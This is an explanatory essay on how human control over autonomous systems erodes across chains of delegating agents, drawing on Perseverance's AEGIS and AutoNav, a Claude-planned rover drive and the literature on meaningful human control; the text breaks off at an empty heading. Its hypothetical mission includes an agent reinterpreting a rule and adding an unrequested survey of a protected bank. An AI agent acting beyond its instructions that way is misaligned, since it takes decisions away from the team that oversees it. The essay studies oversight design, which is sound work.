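# How human control weakens along a chain of autonomous agents, and who should decide where it ends

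## Long missions and chains of autonomous agents

Robots on distant space missions make some decisions on their own because the people responsible for them are too far away to make every decision in time. On May 18, 2022, NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, used its laser to study two rocks that nobody on Earth had picked. NASA credits the choice to a program called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), which looks for the kinds of features that scientists have specified.

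In that case people gave one task to one machine and saw the results soon afterwards. On a longer mission, the team could give a goal to one autonomous system, which hands part of it to a second, which hands part of that to a third. When the last machine starts to drill, the others have already interpreted what the team asked for, and the team may learn about the hole days later. Each time a system passes on part of the task, some of what the people meant can be lost, and they can become less able to see what is happening and to step in. It is hard to say how much control the team still has over the last machine, where control means the power to shape or change what a system does.

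### Why missions delegate

Distance is the plainest reason a Mars rover can't be steered by joystick from Earth. A radio signal takes between four and 24 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, according to NASA's *Space Communications*. The European Space Agency's *Adventures in time and space* gives 25 minutes as the upper figure. A rover that sent a query to Earth would therefore wait between eight and 50 minutes for a reply.

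The working delay is much longer than that. Operators normally send Perseverance its commands once per Martian day, or sol, early in the sol when Earth is in the rover's sky (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024, *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*). If the rover then drives somewhere new, scientists cannot pick rocks there until its pictures reach Earth and the next set of commands goes up, usually one sol later and sometimes more. The pictures also have to wait for a passing orbiter. According to NASA slides from 2021, 99.9% of Perseverance's science data travels through orbiters, which are in view for only about eight minutes a day.

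Sometimes a spacecraft has no link to Earth at all. In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission flew four astronauts around the Moon in a capsule called Orion, and it lost contact with Earth twice, both times as planned. On April 6 the Moon blocked the radio path for about 40 minutes, starting at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time, according to NASA's live log, *Artemis II Flight Day 6*. On April 10 hot plasma built up around the capsule and cut contact as it re-entered the atmosphere. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 10* (2026) records an expected blackout of about six minutes and restored contact by 8:00 p.m., seven minutes after Orion met the upper atmosphere. CFJC Today reported that the capsule re-entered on autopilot. Orion had a crew and established flight-control systems, so this was not a case of AI taking command, as Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided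 Before Launch* points out. But a capsule falling through the atmosphere cannot stop and wait for instructions, so somebody has to decide beforehand what it will do.

Even with a clear path, a mission needs an antenna on the ground. Spacecraft beyond Earth orbit mostly depend on NASA's Deep Space Network, which has 14 working antennas at three sites for more than 40 missions. Demand has at times exceeded supply by 40%, according to *Revitalizing the Deep Space Network to Support NASA's Growing Space Exploration Program*, from NASA's Office of Inspector General. Spacecraft with people aboard get priority. Other missions negotiate for time months ahead, and over five years missions such as Mars Odyssey and New Horizons received between 8,500 and 15,000 fewer tracking hours than they had requested. Old missions still need antenna time as new ones arrive, and some last for decades. Voyager 1,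 launched nearly half a century ago, now needs five antennas to pick up its signal. When the uncrewed Artemis I flew in late 2022, its traffic reduced or delayed data from the Mars rovers and the James Webb Space Telescope, according to Ars Technica's *After nearly breaking, NASA's Deep Space Network "worked well" on Artemis II* (2026). The network did better on Artemis II, judging by that headline, but the Inspector General's office expects demand to grow tenfold by early 2030.

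Operators' time is also scarce. According to NASA, human drivers have planned rover routes by hand for 28 years, studying the terrain and setting waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart. A team that wants longer drives or more rovers needs either more planners or less planning per drive. Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can handle the span of control. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply this idea to AI and ask how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without tiring or letting too many errors through. They give no number and expect the answer to vary with the task.

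### What Perseverance does on its own

AEGIS shows how narrow a delegated decision can be. After a drive, the rover takes a stereo picture with its navigation cameras. The program traces the outlines of rocks and measures features such as size, brightness, shape and distance. It rejects rocks that are unsuitable or unsafe to target and ranks the rest against a profile that the operations team can adjust each time it sends commands. The rover then points its SuperCam instrument at the top-ranked rock and fires a laser at it, typically about 300 times, to find out what the rock is made of.

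The usual profile favours light-toned outcrop, because rock that is still where it formed tends to be paler than the loose material around it. Where there is little outcrop, AEGIS sometimes picks a patch of pale soil between dark stones, which fits the profile but is not the kind of target the profile was meant to find. Francis and colleagues report that this happens in a small minority of cases, and the soil measurement still has some scientific use.

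Scientists accept such misses because the alternative is usually worse. Without AEGIS, the hours after a drive would go unused or be spent on "blind" measurements at spots chosen without a picture. According to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built and runs both rovers, AEGIS hit the preferred kind of target more than 93% of the time in its first year on the older Curiosity rover, compared with roughly 24% expected from blind targeting. By May 11, 2026, AEGIS had selected 293 targets for Perseverance. During one drive of 2.44 kilometres over 83 sols, the human team and AEGIS each chose 56 of the 112 rocks that SuperCam measured. AEGIS chose every target in 12 of the 48 command plans from that stretch.

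Laser pulses leave a mark a millimetre or two wide, so a poor choice of target does little harm. The greater danger is to the rover, since the laser could hit the vehicle's own hardware and sunlight could damage the instrument. AEGIS screens out targets that pose either risk, and separate flight software rejects any command that would break the same rules, whether a person or AEGIS issued it. JPL says no AEGIS command on Perseverance has triggered that second check.

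The rover also does much of its own driving. Its AutoNav software builds a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead and selects the safest path towards a goal. Steven Lee, the project manager, said 90% of drives were done autonomously, in an interview that appears in The Straits Times' *NASA’s Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*. Since late 2023 the rover has also set part of its own schedule. Its On Board Planner makes scheduling decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that this has raised science productivity by more than 10%.

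In December 2025, JPL engineers delegated in a different way on Earth when they had Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. The model analysed images and slope data from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres on December 10.

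NASA's announcement says the route was made "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers reviewed the plan and made minor changes. For instance, they changed it at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, where ground-level images gave a clearer view than the model had. Anthropic has an interest in how the story sounds, but this detail takes some credit away from its own product, so it is probably right. The review matters for control because people with information the model lacked corrected its plan before the rover moved. The engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time, and it is an open question how closely they would review the hundredth such plan.

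People also closely monitor the onboard decisions. Francis and colleagues describe a drive when AutoNav stopped the rover on a slope with the camera facing west into the sun. AEGIS found very few rocks in the glare and rejected them all. One autonomous program had left the rover where another could not work properly, and the mission lost one observation. The operators noticed the problem and pointed the camera away from the west for the rest of that drive campaign.

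### Chains, nodes and relays

A *delegation chain* is a sequence in which a human team gives a task to one autonomous agent, which gives all or part of it to the next, and so on. Each agent in the chain is a *node*. A *handover* is the step at which the human team or a node passes a task to the next node.

A *forwarding relay* passes messages on unchanged, as the orbiters around Mars do when they send Perseverance's data to Earth. A *deciding relay* interprets messages, selects among them or acts on them. An orbiter that studied the rover's pictures and sent down a new list of rocks would be a deciding relay, even if it used the same antenna. A machine's capability doesn't determine which kind of relay it is. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry about chains in which agent A delegates to B and B to C, and each complies with any request that breaks no hard rule. A capable agent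 in such a chain acts as what they call an "unthinking router".

They also hold that delegation transfers authority and responsibility in addition to dividing up a task, and they exclude jobs simple enough for an ordinary subroutine. AEGIS, a modest program on a 133-megahertz processor, is a borderline case. It still seems to count, because it makes a choice that scientists otherwise make themselves.

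By these definitions, Perseverance's chains are very short. AEGIS and AutoNav both run on the rover, under plans that one team sends about once a sol, so each involves a single handover from people to a node. The December drives had two handovers, one to Claude and one to the rover. Engineers could read and change everything that passed from Claude to the rover, so no deciding relay stood between the team and the vehicle.

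Long chains of autonomous agents are still mostly a future prospect in space. Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, is describing an ambition when he asks people to imagine intelligent systems on the ground and in rovers, helicopters and drones. Tremper (2026) judges in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to navigate the unknown and keep human travellers safe.

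Such chains already exist in software. A person gives a request to an orchestrating agent, which splits it up and hands the parts to sub-agents. One might search for information while another writes code, and either might call on further agents. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a normal way to build current systems, though they describe today's arrangements as hard-coded and tightly constrained. They expect far more delegation between agents in future. For now, most evidence about how long chains behave has to come from software.

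### An example mission

The following mission is invented. An Earth team wants rock samples from a dry river channel on Mars that might hold signs of ancient life. It also wants the channel's north bank left untouched so that a later mission can study it uncontaminated. Five autonomous nodes form a chain between the team and the rock, so the team's instructions go through five handovers.

| Handover | From | To | What the receiving node decides |
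|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earth team | Ground planning agent | Which sites to visit this season, and in what order |
| 2 | Ground planning agent | Deep-space relay | Which parts of the plan to send first when link time is short |
| 3 | Deep-space relay | Mars orbiter | Which sites still look safe and worthwhile in its newest images |
| 4 | Mars orbiter | Surface coordinator | Which jobs to give the rover, and how much power each may use |
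| 5 | Surface coordinator | Rover | Which rock to drill, and how to get there |

The first four nodes are all deciding relays. An engineer could build the deep-space relay and the orbiter as forwarding relays instead. The mission would still have five handovers, but two of them would leave the plan unchanged, so the length of a chain alone is a poor guide to what happens to a task. Reports travel back through the same nodes, and each node chooses what is worth passing on. The team deals directly only with the ground planning agent.

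Suppose the rover drills into a rock that nobody on the Earth team picked. That alone is no sign of trouble, since Perseverance's team includes AEGIS, which selects laser targets autonomously, in most plans that involve a drive and is glad of the results. But AEGIS follows a profile that the team set, and its laser barely marks the rock. The hypothetical rover follows an instruction that four other machines have reworked, and nobody can undo the hole. Somewhere between those two cases, the team may stop being in control of what the rover does, even though every node has done its job. Where does the team's control end, and who decides that: the team, the agency that pays for the mission, the companies that built the nodes, or the state, which bears international responsibility for its national space activities under the Outer Space Treaty?

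## What meaningful human control requires

Where the Earth team's control ends depends on what counts as control. The team could lose the power to steer the rover and still receive every picture it takes. It could also keep that power while understanding little about the rover.

### Oversight and control

Laws and standards for AI, including the European Union's AI Act, often call for "human oversight" without making clear whether the people involved must be able to change anything. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates oversight from control, drawing on older writing about how company boards supervise managers. It takes from that writing a definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight means monitoring what others do without doing it oneself. On the paper's account, people exercise control before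 or during an operation to prevent failures, while oversight mostly happens afterwards or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to do better.

Perseverance's team exercises both control and oversight. Operators control AEGIS by adjusting the profile it uses to rank rocks. Scientists look at the rocks it chose a day later, which is oversight because they can't take back the laser pulses. If they dislike the choices and change the profile, their oversight leads to control over the next drive.

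Whether an arrangement counts as control or oversight can depend on where people draw the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects bad products. The inspector oversees the system if it consists of the line alone, but if it includes her, she is part of the factory's control over what it ships. In the example mission, a team that reviews the ground planning agent's plan before sending it controls that plan, but may only oversee the rover's choice of rock four handovers later.

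Oversight also requires understanding, because a person who doesn't know how a system normally responds to change can't recognise a failure, however much data they have. An alarm can help prevent a failure only if the person who hears it has some control over the system, which is why Manheim and Homewood hold that preventive oversight always depends on control.

### From a campaign to two conditions

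The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced it in a 2013 report on the UK government's policy. Wood (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of Article 36, who wanted efforts to prohibit such weapons to focus on control "over individual attacks". Under that standard, a human would have to control each strike, not just the operation as a whole.

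Article 36 named three elements, which Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, sets out in an article for the Modern War Institute:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon, both immediate and longer-term.
- **Action.** A person must do something positive to start the attack.
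- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The idea spread to medicine, driverless cars and AI in general, while diplomats in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". But the three elements mostly describe what a person needs around the time of an attack, and leave open how the machine's behaviour must relate to what that person wants. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of meaningful human control, and proposed two conditions for it.

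The first is *tracking*. A system should, in their words as quoted by Wood, "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive" to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation. These reasons can include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain that a system is responsive to a reason, and so tracks it, if the system would behave differently were the reason different.

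Suppose the rover in the example mission spends a whole season on the south bank because the rocks there score higher. The north bank stays untouched, as the team wanted, but only by luck. The rover would have done the same if the team had never cared about the north bank, and it would have drilled there if the north bank's rocks had scored higher. The tracking condition is therefore not met. "Demonstrably and verifiably" also means that the team must be able to show that its reasons made the difference, and a season without accidents doesn't show that.

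Tracking doesn't specify which reasons count, or whose. Baum and colleagues use a distinction between *proximal* reasons, which are close to the action, and *distal* reasons, which are further from it. A pedestrian in the road is a proximal reason for a self-driving car to brake. The passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly is a distal one. The car can respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction and still not follow the passenger's plan. Similarly, a rover might avoid every steep slope and place its drill perfectly but take samples that don't help answer the scientists' question.

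The second condition, *tracing*, requires that what the system does be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one relevant person. As Baum and colleagues put it, somebody involved in designing or operating the system has to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. A company would violate this condition by putting an untrained operator in charge. A chain could violate it even if everyone were careful, because five companies might each understand the node they built without anyone understanding how the five nodes behave together.

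A system can meet one condition and fail the other. An old spacecraft might still respond to its team's reasons after everyone who understood it has retired, so tracking would hold and tracing would fail. An expert might launch a machine knowing that it will not respond to her reasons. Tracing would hold because she could answer for the result, but tracking would fail.

### Control in the moment and control in advance

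Neither condition specifies when a person has to act, which is the main point of dispute. One side wants a person to be able to intervene while the system acts. In 2016 Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, demanded control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations" and concluded that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee it. This view is attractive because circumstances can change after the last human decision, and a person who is still involved may notice.

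Wood calls this kind of requirement a "ban in disguise". He defends what he calls off-the-loop weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch. Armed forces have used some autonomous defences, such as anti-missile systems, for decades, and a soldier who fires long-range artillery can't call back the shell. He argues that requiring control until impact would make many of these weapons unacceptable too.

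Wood argues that control comes from decisions people make beforehand. He describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration but can't reliably tell them from bulldozers. People who know this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, and deploy it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also program it to switch itself off after an hour and to fire only when several sensors agree. Each limit rules out some of the things that might go wrong. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop but can stay out of the firing loop.

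Wood's argument holds only if the people who deploy the machine understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and keep it within narrow limits of place and time. He excludes machines that keep learning in the field, and he expects precautions to increase as launch and effect move further apart. Most of these conditions are hard to meet on a Mars mission that runs for years, so his argument about weapons with short, bounded tasks only partly applies there.

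Baum and colleagues defend a similar idea for software agents but still allow for intervention. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, the agent saves her almost no work, but if she only reviews its overall behaviour now and then, she may find out too late that it has sent unpublished results to a journalist. Instead, she writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which sets out rules, constraints and values for the agent and specifies when it must stop and consult her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the agenda.

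Baum and colleagues call this *anticipatory oversight*. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, writing the agenda is control, because it shapes the agent's actions in advance, and reading the logs is oversight.

Managers have long delegated work in this way, by setting goals and limits beforehand and judging the results afterwards. But a manager can also ask a human subordinate whether they see why the work matters, listen to the answer and clear up any misunderstanding. The subordinate also brings professional training and a sense of how the organisation works. According to Baum and colleagues, an AI agent offers none of this reliably. A language model, an AI system that produces text, can answer the manager's question fluently, but the conversation may not change how it behaves later. People therefore have to write down the distal reasons that a human colleague would pick up from them. In the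 example mission, the agenda would have to state why the north bank is off limits as well as where it begins.

### Approval without time to read

Suppose the ground planning agent sends a duty officer 400 items for approval ten minutes before the team's antenna time begins. She has a second and a half to review each one, so she approves them all.

Article 36's elements are a better test of meaningful control than the ability to intervene, which she had, since she could have rejected any item. She took a positive action, but she lacked the information those elements require. Tracking fails as well, because the same approvals would have gone through whatever her reasons were. If the rover later drills in the wrong place, the approval can be traced to her through the log, but she didn't understand what she was approving. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person only to tick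 a box, with no real allowance for that person's judgement.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Removing the duty officer would not reduce human control over the mission. Any control people have over those 400 items lies with whoever set the limits the plan had to satisfy.

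Giving her more time would help, but it might not be enough. Wood worries about decision-support systems, which make recommendations and leave the final choice to a person. Because the recommendation comes first, it influences all of the person's later thinking, and people may come to trust it more than their own judgement. Wood calls such systems "will-offloading" when people defer to them, and contrasts them with "will-extending" machines, which carry out what a person has already decided. Trabucco suggests that the display can matter too, since an operator who sees a 95% probability that a target is an enemy may react differently from one who sees a 5% probability that it is not. A person who approves each action can therefore have less control than a planner who set careful limits a week earlier and had no further involvement.

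### A rover that obeys its rules

Now suppose that part of the north bank collapses and spills rock across the boundary, which the rover's instructions define as a line on a map. Without breaking any rule, the rover drills into a fallen block three metres south of the line and contaminates material that the team wanted to keep clean for the later mission.

Nobody could intervene in time, so on the first view the team had no meaningful control over that hole. Wood's position suggests that it did. He imagines a person who sets an office thermostat to 72°F and forgets that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in a cold room. A smarter thermostat might cool the room further because its owner is wearing a thick sweater. Neither device responds to the colleague's needs, but Wood holds that the owner still controls the thermostat and has failed in a duty to the colleague.

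One weakness of the comparison with the rover is that the thermostat's owner knew about the visitor and could have remembered, whereas nobody on the Earth team knew that the bank would collapse. Wood himself says control depends on whether people can reasonably foresee what a machine will do. Manheim and Homewood take a stricter condition from control theory, the mathematical study of how to steer systems. They say people can control a system only if they know it well and get enough feedback. They also think nobody can design controls that limit failures if the context changes or there are no firm bounds on what the machine can do.

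Baum and colleagues' approach at least lets the team prepare beforehand. The team could write in the agenda that the aim is to keep material from the north bank clean, and that the rover should stop and ask if the ground no longer matches its map. Somebody would have to foresee that the map might become wrong, but not the collapse itself. Stopping to ask works well for drilling, because the rock will usually still be there next week, but it would not work for a capsule such as Orion during re-entry.

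### A spacecraft that takes no commands

The asteroid-mining company AstroForge intends its spacecraft Autonomy-1 to complete its whole mission after separation without any command from the ground, according to Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*. The spacecraft will send data to Earth, but the company has said it does not intend to fit a radio that can receive commands. As of Wall's report on September 23, 2026, AstroForge planned to launch in early 2027.

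After separation, the company would have oversight but no control. If the spacecraft ran into trouble, engineers might see the failure in the data but would be unable to respond. If meaningful control requires a person who can intervene, it ends at separation. Under Wood's argument, the company might still keep control through the limits it sets before launch. But he requires people to know their machine well, and AstroForge presents this as the first mission of its kind, so it can't draw on earlier flights flown in the same way.

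Tracing looks easier to satisfy. The people who chose to launch without a command receiver can be identified, and they can answer for the choice if they understand what the spacecraft might do. Tracking can hold only for reasons that people had before launch. If engineers later discover a software fault or another spacecraft in the way, they can't change what Autonomy-1 does. The cycle that Baum and colleagues recommend would also be incomplete, because the company could inspect the results and improve its next mission, but the spacecraft couldn't stop and consult anyone during this one.

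How much this matters depends on what the spacecraft could damage. If a company loses its own probe far from anything else, it loses only its own property. If it used the same design near a crewed station, other people would be at risk and nobody could step in to protect them.

### Too vague, or nothing new?

Some critics think "meaningful human control" is too vague to guide anyone. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre criticised the continued use of the term without agreement on what it means or a clear way to apply it. Merel Ekelhof warned that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which people must apply them.

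This criticism has weakened somewhat. Tracking and tracing give reasons to reject the duty officer's approval and identify what is missing in the other two cases. Engineers have also begun to turn the conditions into measurements. Calvert describes a model for automated driving that scores how much meaningful control each person involved, from the driver outwards, can exert. But measuring control doesn't settle how much is enough, and Trabucco points out that experts still disagree about the threshold.

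Trabucco also doubts that Article 36's elements add much. The law of armed conflict already requires commanders to gather information about a target and the likely effects of an attack. Requiring a person to authorise each strike would give up much of the benefit of autonomy. She thinks that accountability matters, but that it comes after the event and doesn't change how the system behaves.

Her first point depends on how detailed the law of armed conflict already is, so it is weaker in fields with less detailed rules. On accountability, Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control and count liability for harm as oversight. Liability can give people a reason to set better limits next time, though it provides no control at the moment of failure.

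Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they can't follow legal reasoning or adapt to everything that matters morally in their surroundings. Wood replies that international law doesn't require a weapon to do either. He says that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but uses that control recklessly.

He has a point if tracking requires machines to reason about morality. But on Baum and colleagues' reading, it requires only that a machine's behaviour vary with people's reasons. Even a simple thermostat meets that test for its owner's wish for a warm room, though not for the owner's concern about a sick colleague. The dispute is therefore partly about which reasons should count and partly about whether to call the failure a lack of control or a careless use of it. The label hardly matters for one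 person with one thermostat, but it matters more in a chain of five nodes. Calling the failure careless suggests that the people at the top could fix it by taking more care, when their care may never affect what the last machine does.

Wood and Trabucco both want to keep the idea of meaningful human control. Wood accepts it as a minimum condition for using autonomous systems. Trabucco wants people to look for it throughout a weapon's life, in how developers design it, whether planners choose to use it in an empty desert or a city, and what the operator does at the end. She doesn't claim that these stages together always provide meaningful control.

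### Agents that interpret their instructions

Wood's case for control in advance is strongest when a machine applies its rules mechanically. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argued in 2026 that agents built on language models move interpretation and initiative away from people. If she is right, setting limits in advance gives people less control over these agents than over the anti-tank weapon. The weapon applies a fixed threshold for engine noise, while an agent has to decide what an instruction in ordinary language covers.

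The instruction "leave the north bank untouched" requires interpretation, because the ground planning agent has to decide whether the rover may drive across the bank as long as it doesn't drill. The agent would be taking initiative if it added a close survey of the bank that nobody asked for, because better pictures would help it choose sites elsewhere. Both choices could be sensible. The team set its limits beforehand, but the agent's reading of them determines what the rover does.

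The team could leave the agents less to interpret by programming the drill not to work inside fixed coordinates. That would stop an agent from reading the rule too loosely, but it would not have protected the fallen block, which lay outside that area. To protect the block, the rover needs to receive the team's reason for the rule as well as the coordinates, and four other nodes handle that reason before it reaches the rover.

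## How control is lost as decisions are passed on

### Inside one handover

In the fourth handover of the example mission, the Mars orbiter gives the surface coordinator the job of collecting samples at three sites on the south bank. The orbiter formulates the job and transmits it. The coordinator receives the message, stores some version of it, and later uses that version to write instructions for the rover. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) list the same four steps for messages between people: formulating, transmitting, receiving and remembering. They expect some content to be lost, added or changed at each step.

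The coordinator needs four things from the orbiter: the purpose of the job, the authority to do it, the relevant information, and a clear understanding of who answers for the result. It can receive any of these without the others.

The purpose of a task is easy to leave out because the instructions look complete without it. The coordinator can start work with just a list of three sites. But if loose sand blocks the way to one of them, the coordinator has to pick a substitute, and it will pick badly if it doesn't know that the team wants rocks that might hold signs of ancient life.

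A careful coordinator would ask, but many agents would not. Tomašev and colleagues explain this with an idea from research on organisations. People who accept someone's authority develop a *zone of indifference*, a range of instructions that they carry out without critical thought. In current AI systems, safety filters and standing instructions set the limits of this zone. "Sample these three sites" falls well inside it, so if the orbiter has misunderstood the team, the coordinator passes the misunderstanding on to the rover.

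Differences in ability can make this worse. Aviation researchers use the term *authority gradient* for a gap in experience or rank that hinders communication. A senior person may leave things out because she assumes her junior knows them, and the junior may not dare to question her. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar trouble between AI agents. A capable agent may overestimate the one below it, and the lower agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because its training favours following instructions and pleasing the user.

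They propose building in "dynamic cognitive friction", which means an agent should notice when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and then challenge the sender or ask a human. They don't show that anyone has met this design goal. If agents ask too often, people start approving queries out of habit. On Mars, a query that goes all the way to Earth can also delay work by a sol.

### Passing on less power than one has

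The orbiter also has to give the coordinator permission to use the rover. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into four sets of rights, covering the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control deals only with the data. For example, a coordinator may need pictures of the north bank to plan a safe route without needing permission to drill there.

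Authority is passed on improperly when an agent hands over all of its permissions. As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues favour *privilege attenuation*, in which an agent that delegates part of a task passes on only the permissions that part requires. As an example, they describe a digital token that gives read-only access to one folder on a shared drive. Each agent down the chain can add restrictions before passing the token on.

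In the example mission, the team might permit drilling anywhere in the channel except the north bank. The orbiter would pass on permission for three sites, and the coordinator would permit the rover to drill one hole at one of them. A faulty rover could then do little damage elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues also want rules about which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent that is good at a job may still be bad at judging whether another agent can be trusted with it.

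Smaller permissions limit what a node can do wrong, but they don't convey what the team wants, so they would not have saved the fallen block, and neither would fixed drilling coordinates. A node could also restrict permissions too much. A rover allowed only to reach one site and drill might not be allowed to back away from a slope that starts to slide, so each node should pass on the full power to stop or retreat.

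Common software doesn't yet support this well. Tomašev and colleagues found that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, gives a caller full use of a tool, with no built-in way to limit the caller to certain operations. They also found that it lacks rules for permissions in long chains of agents.

### What the next node knows, and who answers for it

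The coordinator needs some of the orbiter's information about the three sites, such as how steep they are, how old the pictures are, and which rocks the orbiter rejected and why. The orbiter can't send everything, so it has to predict which details will matter to machines that observe the ground up close, and it may be wrong even if it interprets the purpose perfectly. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend an auditable record that runs from the source data to the final action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. With such a record, the team could later work out what information each node had, but the coordinator would benefit only if it could read the record before acting.

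Accountability is harder to pass on, because it has to end with someone who can bear it. Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a series of contracts. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has no contract with C. If C's failure harms A, A holds B liable. B can't excuse itself by blaming C, but it can seek compensation from C. A long chain can still leave an "accountability vacuum", because nobody can reasonably expect the person at the top to audit an agent many steps away.

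Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or halt and ask a human for fresh authority. Accepting liability is meaningful if a company that can pay damages backs the agent. If one space agency owns all five nodes, contracts between them only shift blame within the agency. Payment also wouldn't clean a contaminated rock, so halting is better for a mission that drills holes. This fits Tomašev and colleagues' view that irreversible tasks need stricter firebreaks than reversible ones.

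### How small losses compound

*Intent loss* is the share of what the human team meant that no longer governs a node's action. Suppose each handover loses the same share, ε, of whatever intent reaches it. One handover leaves 1 − ε of the original. The next leaves 1 − ε of that, and so on, so after k handovers the loss is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

If ε is 3%, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. If ε is 10%, five handovers lose 41%. These values of ε are illustrations, since real losses depend on the agents and the task.

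For a large plan with many parts, 14% can be the share of the plan that no longer has any effect. For a single rule, such as the one about the north bank, it makes more sense as a probability. If the rule has a 3% chance of being dropped at each handover, there is about a one in seven chance that it no longer constrains the rover at the end. That risk is high because breaking the rule once is enough to cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

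This reasoning comes from economics. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, wanted to explain why firms don't grow without limit. He started from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a picture along a line, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites. A drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had redrawn it. Participants often believed they had kept everything important.

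Williamson thought a firm's instructions and reports go through the same process. He defined control, α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. In a firm with n levels and the same α at each step, control from top to bottom is α^(n−1), which is the formula above with α in place of 1 − ε. The loss can also differ from step to step. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, 90% of the instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, so the worker receives 85.5% intact.

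Growth is still profitable at first, because each new level brings in many more workers. If every manager supervises ten people and α is 0.9, one more level multiplies the workforce and the wage bill by ten but useful output only by nine. Eventually, another level costs more than it earns. If α were one, output would grow as fast as wages, and control loss would not limit growth.

In the example mission, however, each node has only one subordinate, so adding a node lengthens the chain without adding workers. An extra node is worth adding only if it helps in some other way, such as by making a decision that Earth is too far away to make in time.

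Williamson held that control is lost even when subordinates fully share their superiors' goals, and that conflicting goals make the loss worse. A chain of five agents with no hidden goals could therefore still drift from what the team intended.

### Why a later node can't restore what is missing

Information theory supports part of Williamson's argument. Let T be the team's intent and M₁ the message that the ground planning agent sends. The deep-space relay sees only M₁ and writes a new message, M₂. Then

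I(T; M₁) ≥ I(T; M₂)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the *data processing inequality*. The relay can summarise, translate or rearrange M₁, but M₂ can't hold more information about the team's intent than M₁ did.

Suppose the ground planning agent sends the north bank's boundary without the reason for it. The relay might guess that the team wants to keep the bank clean, since planetary scientists often do. But it would make the same guess for any team that sent the same message, including one that only wanted to keep the rover away from falling rocks.

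The inequality shows that a node can't recover what was lost earlier if it receives only its predecessor's message. It doesn't show that every handover loses something, because the two sides are equal when a relay forwards the message unchanged or a summary keeps everything relevant to what the team wants. It also doesn't give a value for ε.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the inequality to AI agents that answer questions. An ideal agent with the full context can do at least as well as one that sees only messages based on that context, because it could write those messages itself and reason from them in the same way.

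A perfect reader would never do worse with more material, but real language models don't use long or noisy material perfectly. Tran and Kiela accept that a well-designed group of agents may do better than a single agent that overlooks much of what it receives. Giving the rover every document from ten years of planning might therefore work worse than giving it one page with clear instructions and the reasons for them.

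### When losses don't follow the formula

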